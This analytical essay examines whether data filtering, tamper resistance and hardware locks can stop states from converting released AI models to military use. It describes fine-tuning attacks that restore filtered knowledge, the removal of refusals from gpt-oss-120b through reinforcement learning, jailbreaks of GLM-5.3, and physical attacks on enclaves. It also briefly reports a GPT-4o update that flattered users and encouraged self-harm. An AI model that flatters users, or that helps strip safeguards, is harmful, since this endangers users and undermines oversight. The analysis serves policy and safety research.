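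The researchers trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens formed a separate training stage with more scientific and instructional material. Even when both filtering stages ran on all the text, filtering used 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

The table gives some of the results before any attack. The first test uses only WMDP biology questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. (On the full set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.) The second test measures the probability the model assigns to each option separately, without showing it the options side by side. Guessing scores 25% on both.

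| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown (%) | Hazardous biology, options separate (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word search only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word search, with the second stage added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Filtering lowered general ability by half a point at most, whereas TAR's biosecurity safeguard lowered general knowledge by more than 12 points. But the benefit of filtering is smaller than "never learned" suggests. The filtered models scored close to guessing when the answer options were separate, but kept half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. The researchers suspect that some of this remaining lead comes from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

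The unfiltered model also had limited expertise. To save compute, the researchers stopped adding training once it scored 50% on the public version of the biology test. The experiment does not show how much a filtered model would know if it had a hundred times more training and could infer forbidden facts from permitted ones.

### How long the ignorance lasts

The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers for two passes, or 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the collection includes papers from which the exam questions were drawn. *Deep Ignorance* reports substantial resistance throughout the attack, more than ten times what the best earlier methods achieved.

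Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom also work at the AI Security Institute, describe 10,000 steps as the most that it takes to recover the lost performance. On that reading, the safeguard stopped working at roughly the end of the attack and would not have held for another 10,000 steps.

The attack uses about 300 million tokens, which is about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining and no more than an ordinary military fine-tuning project. A single pass over EdgeRunner's 1.6 million records would also take about 300 million tokens if the records averaged 190 tokens each. A government already planning to fine-tune a model on its own material might barely notice the extra work.

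Later studies found filtering much less durable. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to 1 billion weights and used medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine, then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens.

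That is 3,000 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, possibly long before it can answer an exam question about a particular virus. The experiments also differ in model size and subject. The 10,000-step result comes from one model, one subject and one exam, so an agreement could not treat it as the strength of filtering in general.

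Glarou and Jaggi wanted to know whether a developer could do better by using the removed documents as well as leaving them out. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step on removed medical documents in the wrong direction, so that the model gets worse at predicting them. In simplified form:

θ ← θ + c · η · ∇ℓ(θ; removed documents)

where ℓ is the prediction error, ∇ℓ is the direction in which it rises fastest, η is the ordinary learning rate and c is a multiplier, set at 3 for the largest model. The comparison at that size included RMU, which they applied after filtering, and a finer filter that removes single words instead of whole documents.

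| Method | Rise in error on medical questions | Rise in error on biology questions | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| Filtering single words | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2,090,000 |

Before the attack, the model with RMU showed the least knowledge of medicine, but restoring that knowledge took only 1.5 times as many tokens as it did for the model with filtering alone. A tester who only asked these models questions would have ranked RMU first, so inspectors who want to know how durable a safeguard is have to try fine-tuning the model themselves.

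Suppression during pretraining made the attacker's job 20 times longer. The advantage grew with model size and was threefold at 113 million weights. This is encouraging, though 2 million tokens is still a very small fine-tuning job.

*Deep Ignorance* reports a failed attempt to go beyond filtering. The researchers rewrote the hazardous papers to contain false information and added them to the last stage of training, reasoning that a misinformed model would be harder to teach than an ignorant one. The false papers often raised the model's scores, possibly because they made it more attentive to biology in general and so better at spotting plausible answers.

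Biology also has specialised models, such as protein language models, which predict missing parts of protein sequences much as a chatbot predicts words. Developers already leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained a family of these models, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. They then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein. As the unfiltered models grew, they improved on viral proteins by 0.196 on a correlation scale, while the filtered models gained only 0.071. Both improved equally on other proteins. Filtering therefore reduced ability with viruses more in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

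Then they fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences, and nearly all the lost performance came back. For the largest model, this took about $80 worth of compute, less than half of one per cent of what pretraining would need by a standard estimate. Larger models needed more compute, and the share of the pretraining data that an attacker needed also rose with model size. Supporters of filtering can reasonably hope that this continues, but an earlier study of text models found no such rise in the share, and the largest model here is about a thousandth the size of today's largest released ones.

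### Information supplied by the user

Filtering weapons knowledge out of the training data does not stop users of a converted model from supplying that knowledge themselves, by pasting a document into the prompt or connecting the model to a searchable archive.

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. It used 1,000 questions about the abstracts of hazardous papers, written to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking was a much better defence here, because it interferes with the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore cover some of each other's weaknesses, and together they also resisted several other attacks better than either did alone.

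Then the researchers fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts as well. No defence they tested survived that, including the combined one.

The researchers think attacks that need a search tool matter less than they seem to, because a model adds little for a person who can already find the dangerous document. This is fair for a lone amateur with one document, but a weapons laboratory has tens of thousands of documents and wants a model that can compare them, find the contradictions and suggest the next experiment. Almost all of the model's value to the laboratory is in its reasoning, which the filter was designed to leave intact.

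### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers have said for some time that they filter hazardous content from their data, usually without saying what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave more detail in October 2026, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with close to 3 trillion weights. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training.

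Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it that. The company traced the ability to security-related text in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it meant to release and kept the general programming tasks.

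It then tested the results on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removals.

The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but general improvement added about six times as many points to the model's score as the removals took away. The old model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new model would have gained 57 points over Kimi K3 without the removals, and it still gained nearly 48 with them.

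This filtering was weaker than that in *Deep Ignorance* because Moonshot started from Kimi K3 and filtered only the data for later training stages. Whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining was presumably still there. A developer who filtered from the start of pretraining might do better, but I would not expect a large improvement, because exploiting a program and fixing it both require understanding what it does and where it can go wrong.

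Even if the filter on Kimi had been perfect, a state could easily have used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash instead, a rival released model that scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's count, higher than the filtered Kimi. Moonshot's stated aim, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A developer can meet that standard while releasing models that are better at hacking every year, as long as closed models stay ahead.

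Moonshot does not say in its launch post whether fine-tuning would bring back the missing 9.5 points. OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. Outsiders have been able to run one on Kimi since early November, when Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), but no one seems to have published a result by early December. The British and American government institutes that produced the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) would be well placed to run the test.

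The ability may well return, because exploits are unusually easy to train on: a computer can check whether an attack worked. A government would need flawed programs, which are plentiful, and enough chips to train a very large model by trial and error, but it would not need the text that Moonshot removed.

### Which military abilities a filter can reach

Filtering has failed for some kinds of behaviour. Two research groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so a model trained without those documents doesn't learn it. A tendency to be rude or to comply with bad requests requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up almost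 anywhere in its training data.

Most military abilities are skills that a model builds from an enormous number of ordinary documents. Filtering the training data will probably work on a military ability only to the extent that the ability depends on specific facts that few civilian documents contain.

Knowledge about pathogens comes closest to being separable from the rest of a model's training data, because the facts are specialised, the literature is easy to recognise, and most users would never miss it. Even so, removing the data only partly removes the capability. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data, most of the loss in performance was on one family, the retroviruses. The filtered model predicted the effects of mutations in the influenza family almost as well as the unfiltered one, apparently because it could learn enough from other proteins.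 The details of nuclear and chemical weapons design may also be partly separable, but the experiments discussed here do not cover them.

The Kimi evidence suggests that hacking is mostly general skill. Military planning probably relies on general skill even more. An officer has to estimate times and distances, allocate scarce supplies and guess what an opponent will do, and a model can learn all of that from business, history, engineering and games. Doctrine is the specifically military part, and a developer could filter field manuals out of the training data. But an army could put its manuals in the prompt, and the experiment with abstracts suggests that the model would use them well.

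Filtering has a different problem with targeting, because a civilian training set may contain little to remove. To recognise a particular launcher from a drone, a model needs labelled pictures of that launcher taken from above, and armed forces have far more of these than are on the public internet. The military can take a civilian model that already has a general ability to interpret images and train it on those pictures.

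A filter for "military" content would also have to be very broad. The word-search filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded more than 8% of the pretraining documents to keep out one branch of biology. A similar list of military terms would catch a good deal of the world's news and history, and much writing on aviation, shipping, medicine and radio. *Deep Ignorance* also started with thousands of papers that experts had already sorted into hazardous and harmless. No such collection exists for military planning, and experts seem unlikely to agree on one.

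One variant might suit governments better. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that train a model to store a chosen kind of knowledge in a small subset of its weights, which the developer can delete before release. The developer then has a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. A government could keep the complete model for its own laboratories, so other states might reasonably question how much the safeguard contributes to arms control.

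For a state, though, the main obstacle is data. *Deep Ignorance* accepts that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost. It predicts that suitable training material will become the limiting factor, and notes that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Material for an actual weapon would be harder to assemble, since few people have the expertise and most of them work for governments.

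A state with an established weapons programme already has the test records, failed designs and laboratory notes, and employs people who can tell which of them are right. No developer's filter could have reached those documents, and they are likely to be better training material than anything a filter removed. A government without such a programme would have to work from the open literature, with fewer experts to sort it, so a model that had not been trained on that literature could cause it a real delay.

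## The view that weights should run only on approved hardware

Even with tamper resistance or data filtering, a state can run and retrain the model's weights on any suitable computer. Some researchers would rather make the weights useless on unapproved hardware, without changing the model's knowledge or behaviour.

If weights run only on approved hardware, the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which knowledge is military, and the model need not lose any ability on an approved machine. The lock can also rely on encryption, which has a much better record against determined attackers than safety training has. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that fine-tuning to strip out safeguards takes so little computing that regulators who watch for large training runs will miss it. Gomes would therefore put the controls in the chips that do the computing. *Toward a Global Regime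 for Compute Governance* (2025) describes an international version called model locking, in which AI chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and only authorised chips, or chips held by an oversight body, could decrypt them.

A hardware lock controls where a model runs but not how people use it. An army with approved chips could still paste its field manuals into the prompt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* accepts that locking does not prevent misuse by those with authorised access. How much a lock hinders conversion depends mainly on whether the holder of an approved machine can retrain the model or extract the weights, and the proposed locks differ greatly on this.

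### Locks made from a chip's own characteristics

Some chips have circuits for a compact number format that others lack, and some can skip weights that are zero. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes using such differences to make soft locks, which leave a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware, and hard locks, which leave it useless there.

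To make a soft lock, they fine-tuned a model to do well in one form and badly in another. For a lock based on zeros, training minimises

L(p₁) + λ · (ε − L(p₂))²

where L(p) is the model's loss after a fraction p of its weights has become zero. The approved form has the fraction p₁, the unapproved form has p₂, and ε is a deliberately bad target. The first term keeps the approved form accurate, and the second pulls the other form towards the bad target. One image classifier kept its accuracy of 93% on CIFAR-10 in the approved form. Removing a quarter of its weights reduced this to about 10%, which is no better than guessing. Locks based on number formats were less reliable. When both formats used 8 bits, the lock cost the model 41 percentage points of accuracy in the approved format and only another 6 in the other.

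Someone with the wrong chip can run the approved form by imitating the missing feature in software. This roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. A single matrix multiplication, the basic operation in these models, took 2.7 to 3.5 times as long. A state could use more chips to make up for the lost speed, or retrain the model to remove the lock. For one version of the lock, about five passes over the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy, although versions that targeted smaller fractions of zeros resisted this retraining better.

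A hard lock derives a key from a measurement of the chip, such as the number of clock cycles it takes to perform a long series of additions. The developer scrambles the weights with this key, and an approved machine repeats the measurement to unscramble them as it loads the model. A test classifier scored its original 95.4% with the right key and 10% with a wrong one. Unscrambling took at most a few seconds and did not slow the model afterwards.

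The timing measurement has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. On the small test model, each guess took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time, so trying every value would take one processor between 4 and 33 days, and a thousand processors less than an hour. Each guess would take longer with a large model, because the attacker has to run the model to see whether it works. But a state could buy the right chip. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card, and its RTX A6000, a workstation card, even gave identical measurements. Clifford and colleagues did not design their locks to stop anyone with physical access to the approved hardware.

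### Encrypted weights and attestation

A stronger design keeps the key out of the user's hands. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a processor that is meant to be closed even to the machine's owner. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the encrypted file. Running the model then works like this:

1. The user starts the developer's approved software inside the enclave and loads the encrypted file.
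2. The processor computes a short digest of that software and signs it with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The machine sends the signed digest to whoever holds the decryption key. This proof of identity is called attestation.
4. The key holder checks that the chip is genuine and the software is the approved version, then sends the decryption key to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and passes out only its answers.

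Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypted every weight in three small image classifiers and tested what an attacker could do without the key. With wrong keys, the models did no better than random guessing, and retraining them on 10% of the original data brought no improvement. The same kind of attack had recovered accuracies of 79% and 82% against an earlier lock, which built the key into the model during training.

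A properly encrypted model is therefore about as useful as random weights to someone without the key. Henderson and colleagues set this standard for self-destructing models, and training methods have come close to it only in small experiments. Alam and colleagues also encrypted only small models, with at most 1.25 million weights, but their result should carry over to large ones because it depends on the encryption and hardly at all on the model. It also depends on the key staying secret, and Alam and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot extract the key from the chip.

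The approved software determines whether the user can fine-tune the model. If the software only answers questions, the user cannot convert the model while the lock holds. If it also allows fine-tuning, somebody has to decide which training runs to permit, which again requires the difficult task of separating military text from civilian text. The starting rules that Gomes proposes would not settle this, because they would make chips keep a signed record of training runs above some threshold of compute, and a military fine-tuning job could easily fall below it.

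Speed is a further problem, because most enclaves protect ordinary processors, which are slow at running large models. Gomes cites tests of DeepSeek models in which graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast. The problem is probably temporary, since Nvidia has included enclave features in its data-centre chips since the H100.

### Keys that belong to one chip

A developer can also approve individual chips instead of a whole product line, because no two chips leave the factory exactly alike. In one common type of memory, each cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The resulting pattern is nearly the same every time on one chip but different on others. Engineers call a feature like this a physically unclonable function, and researchers have found one in the memory of Nvidia graphics chips.

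The machine reads the memory pattern, corrects the few per cent of cells that differ between readings, and derives a key. The developer encrypts a copy of the weights that only this key can decrypt. The pattern can supply more than 256 bits, too many for anyone to guess, and the file is useless on any other chip. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using enclaves for similar licences, with weights that users cannot transfer between devices.

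A chip-specific key protects the weights in storage and in transit, but not after the chip has decrypted them. The hard locks of Clifford and colleagues unscramble the model in memory as it loads, so an owner who can read that memory can get the weights. To protect the decrypted weights, a developer would need to combine the key with an enclave or build the lock into the arithmetic. *LLA* (2025) builds the lock into the arithmetic. The distributed model shuffles some of its intermediate values, and an AI chip with extra locking circuits needs the correct key to produce sensible results.

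Locking weights to single chips also complicates distribution, because the developer has to prepare a separate licence for every chip and issue a new one when a chip fails.

### Weights built into the chip

An ordinary AI chip fetches each weight from memory and feeds it to a circuit that can multiply any two numbers. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes giving each weight its own small circuit that can multiply only by that weight. The chip then has no file of weights for software to copy, and nobody can change the model without making a new chip.

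Li's design exists only as a simulation and some very small prototypes, but the Toronto company Taalas has made a chip on the same principle. It runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at close to 17,000 tokens per second, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The article also reported in August that the chip maker AMD had agreed to buy Taalas. A new model requires a new chip, but only two of its more than 100 layers have to change, and Taalas says it can have a design ready for the factory in about two months.

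Taalas built its chip for speed. The chip does not protect Llama 3.1 8B, because anyone can download that model's weights. It also allows some fine-tuning, since it accepts a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). Small add-ons of this kind were the most successful attack on TAR's biosecurity safeguard. Training an adapter normally requires access to the base weights, so it would be much harder for a model that existed only in silicon. Li also suggests a hybrid chip that keeps 30–40% of the weights in rewritable memory so that owners can adapt the model, but this would give up much of the protection against conversion.

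The table shows what each design allows someone who has the approved machine and does not attack the chip.

| Design | Run the model | Fine-tune it | Copy it | Read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft lock | Anywhere, with a loss of speed or accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard lock based on a chip's timing | On any chip with the same timing | Yes, after unscrambling | Yes, after unscrambling | Yes, from memory |
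| Encrypted weights in an enclave | While the key holder approves | Only through approved software | Only in encrypted form | No |
| Key from one chip, without an enclave | On that chip | Yes, after decryption | Yes, after decryption | Yes, from memory |
| Weights built into silicon | On that chip | At most with a small add-on | No | No |

### A state with a laboratory

A state has no reason to refrain from tampering with the chip. It owns the machines, can ruin as many as it likes in the attempt, and can spend years on the work.

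Existing enclaves would probably not stop an adversary with physical access to the hardware from getting around this restriction. In 2025, research by Daniel Genkin of Georgia Tech revealed serious weaknesses to physical attack in enclaves from Nvidia, AMD and Intel (Georgia Tech, *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*). AMD replied that it did not plan a fix, because it had never designed the product to resist physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). In September 2026 another physical attack defeated Intel's and AMD's protections (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). AMD's position is defensible for a customer who rents a machine in a well-guarded data centre, but with a locked model, the data centre's owner may be the adversary.

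Attestation shows which software a machine is running but not where the machine is. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that a client could check a genuine machine and still send its secrets to a different, compromised one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A key holder relying on a protocol with this flaw might send the decryption key to the wrong machine.

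Better hardware might be more effective. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which seals the AI chip, its memory and a second processor inside a protective enclosure. The second processor monitors everything that goes into or out of the AI chip and can enforce rules on its use, which could include rules on fine-tuning. If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has extensively tested anti-tamper techniques on the powerful chips used for AI training. Those chips also give off a lot of heat, and the enclosure has to let it out without giving attackers access to the hardware inside.

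*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts states with specialised chip laboratories in the highest of its three tiers of adversary. Its goal against them drops from making tampering impossible to ensuring that tampering leaves traces. This follows the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a state has interfered with nuclear material or equipment. The approach could work for a data centre that inspectors visit regularly, but it would work less well for a model on tens of thousands of chips, because a state could take a few chips to a laboratory and report that they had failed or gone missing.

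Building the weights into silicon makes reading them slower and more expensive. Li estimates that it raises the cost of extraction from $2,000 to over $50,000 and that the work would take three to six months on an older type of chip. The $50,000 looks low by Li's own figures, because renting a suitable laboratory costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day. Three months of continuous use would cost at least $450,000, and buying the equipment would cost up to $2 million. All of these sums are trivial for a government. Li also warns that a skilled attacker might find a cheaper way to extract the weights.

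The delay may matter more than the money. If every new model took six months to extract, a state that depended on extraction would always be using models at least six months old.

### One extraction is enough

Every copy of a locked model contains the same weights. Once a state has read them from one machine, it has an ordinary file that it can copy without limit, give to an ally, run on chips that have no lock, and fine-tune as cheaply as any unprotected model. Giving each chip its own key does not help, because every key opens the same model. As *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) observes, an enclave secures the environment in which a model runs but not the model itself, and a fully working copy can be taken out.

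This puts the defender at a great disadvantage. Suppose that an attack on any one chip has only a 1% chance of success and that attempts are independent. A state that tries it on 300 chips will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

In practice the defender's odds would probably be worse, since the state's engineers would learn from failed attacks. The state may not need to attack a chip, because the developer presumably has the original, unlocked weights, which spies could steal.

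Extraction done in secret is a particular problem for an agreement with inspections. If extraction takes 180 days and fine-tuning takes 30, the first conversion takes 210 days. Later conversions of the same model skip extraction and take only 30 days, but governments that don't know about the extraction may keep planning their inspections around 210.

### Who holds the keys

Someone has to decide which machines to approve. If a company holds the keys, its home government can probably compel it to withhold them. Gomes suggests licences that a chip can check offline and that the authorities renew at intervals. When a licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop. This suits isolated networks better than constant supervision does, but the authorities could refuse any renewal. A ministry that built its logistics around a locked model would have to plan for a refusal during a crisis.

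The flexHEG design would let several governments share control, with a quorum setting the rules. If a licence needed signatures from five of nine states, no single government could switch off a rival's machines, but any five could do so by refusing to sign. A country that expected to be in the minority would have little reason to join.

A government would also have to trust the hardware. Gomes notes that Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Most other governments would be accepting an off-switch in equipment they cannot build and could not fully inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* regards backdoors added during design or manufacture as a more serious threat from states than attacks on finished chips. A government with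 influence over a factory could use such a backdoor to bypass the lock or to get into everyone else's machines.

Governments that disliked these terms could use a model without a lock, such as the capable ones that Moonshot and DeepSeek publish. Unless the successors to those models were locked too, the cheapest way to get a military model would not require approved hardware.

### Whether a locked model is still released

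For Gomes, the important feature of a released model is that users can run and fine-tune it without continuing to depend on a central provider. A soft-locked model still allows this, though inconveniently, but an encrypted model that needs a licence from abroad does not. Users of the encrypted model can keep their data at home and perhaps work offline, but they cannot study the weights or adapt them freely, and their access can end. A treaty that gave special treatment to released models would have to specify which of these kinds it covered.

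Whether a hardware lock hinders a state seeking a military model depends on what the developer would have done without the lock. If the developer would have published the weights openly, the lock makes them harder for the state to use, although the state can still train another model on the locked model's answers. If the developer would have kept the model on its own servers, shipping locked copies gives the state physical possession of machines that contain the weights.

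## The view that no safeguard on released weights can bind a state

A hardware lock is meant to prevent the user from obtaining the weights. Sceptics think that once the weights are public, no safeguard can bind a state, meaning that the other parties to an agreement could never rely on a safeguard to stop a government from converting a model. They base this partly on what a government can do with weights it has and partly on the other models it could use.

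### The argument from possession

1. A state that downloads the weights controls them completely. It can change any number in the file and run the result on its own machines, without any filters the developer supplied alongside.
2. It can try as many methods of conversion as it likes, and nobody outside sees the attempts.
3. It needs only one success, because it can copy the converted model.
4. The developer cannot recall the weights or repair the safeguard after release, while methods of attack keep improving.
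5. No known safeguard leaves a model useful and also survives enough fine-tuning on enough data.
6. Therefore a state that wants to convert a released model, and can pay for the attempts, will sooner or later succeed.

For weights that anyone can download, the first four premises are hard to dispute. Casper and colleagues illustrate the fourth with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer who publishes the weights also permanently loses the ability to monitor users and control their access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

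The fifth premise rests on experience. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples. When other teams attacked the same kinds of safeguard, the best lasted several hundred fine-tuning steps. Most of these tests used only fine-tuning. An attacker can also delete some of the weights, merge the model with another or store its numbers less precisely, but researchers have not yet systematically tested these methods on tamper-resistant models.

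Taken literally, though, the fifth premise is nearly trivial. Someone who fine-tunes for long enough on enough data has in effect trained a new model, and would have succeeded even starting from random weights. A safeguard that forced a state to do all that work would be consistent with every premise above, but would remove the whole advantage of downloading the model. So the argument shows that conversion is possible, but not that it would take little work.

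Casper and colleagues accept this and say that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning onerous. But they doubt that anyone can make it onerous enough to matter, because even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Models already released

The second argument would hold even if a safeguard were perfect, because a state can start from its own model or from an unprotected released one. How much the state loses by doing so depends on how good the released models are.

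Released models are about three months behind the best closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, the best released model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model on sale, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American released model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

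The gap is wider in hacking. AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading released model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity index run by the research group Epoch AI. The best closed models scored 171, and had scored about 160 six or seven months earlier.

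GLM-5.3 is probably the clearest example of a substitute. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, then published them under the MIT licence. That licence permits any use, including military use. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the model used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

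Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but government testers had similar results with other released models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's tasks, and the testers simply asked again. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network.

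A safeguard on the next released model can therefore deny a state only the capabilities that model has beyond the best unprotected one, a lead that is currently a matter of months. States also have many other models to choose from. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 important releases between February 2023 and August 2026, and no developer can withdraw the copies that others have made.

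These comparisons may overstate how capable the released models are. Epoch AI gave six leading models realistic tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and drafting short research articles, and the released ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. None of the tests measures military planning or weapons design.

A more serious weakness is that substitutes become outdated. If every developer adopted an effective safeguard tomorrow, GLM-5.3 would stay the same while new models improved, and in two years a state might find it a poor starting point. The argument from substitutes therefore assumes that somebody will keep publishing strong unprotected models, or that the state can build its own.

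Both assumptions look reasonable for now. Chinese developers have a commercial motive to publish their models' weights because American export controls limit their supply of chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Scientific American) that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own computers.

Very few states could build their own frontier models, since the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. Those two governments have strong domestic models, so a safeguard on released models would hardly constrain them. Most other governments have much less to fall back on, so a safeguard that every developer adopted could constrain them.

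### Judging the converted model

Sceptics would have developers assume that somebody will convert the model, and decide whether to release it by asking what the converted version could do. Let W(m) be the best performance that anyone could get out of model m on some dangerous task after converting it, and let B be the highest W among models already released. A developer can then apply an absolute test and a marginal one:

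W(m) < H

W(m) − B ≤ ε

H is the level of ability at which a release becomes unacceptable, and ε is the small increase over what is already available that the developer is willing to accept. Refusal training doesn't affect either test, because anyone converting the model would remove it. Data filtering would count only if W stayed lower after the attacker tried to restore the missing knowledge.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* takes a similar position. It would allow developers to release a model's weights only if they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks, regardless of commercial pressure or what others have released. Few developers have produced such evidence. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release.

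### OpenAI's attack on its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous in biology and hacking. The researchers imagined an adversary that had skilled staff, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

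The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering scores on general science questions.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned, and gave it public and internal collections of biology problems. In early experiments, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into real protocols, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

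The table compares the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with the released models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with released models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
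| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

The converted model beat human experts on the long answers but remained below them at debugging protocols.

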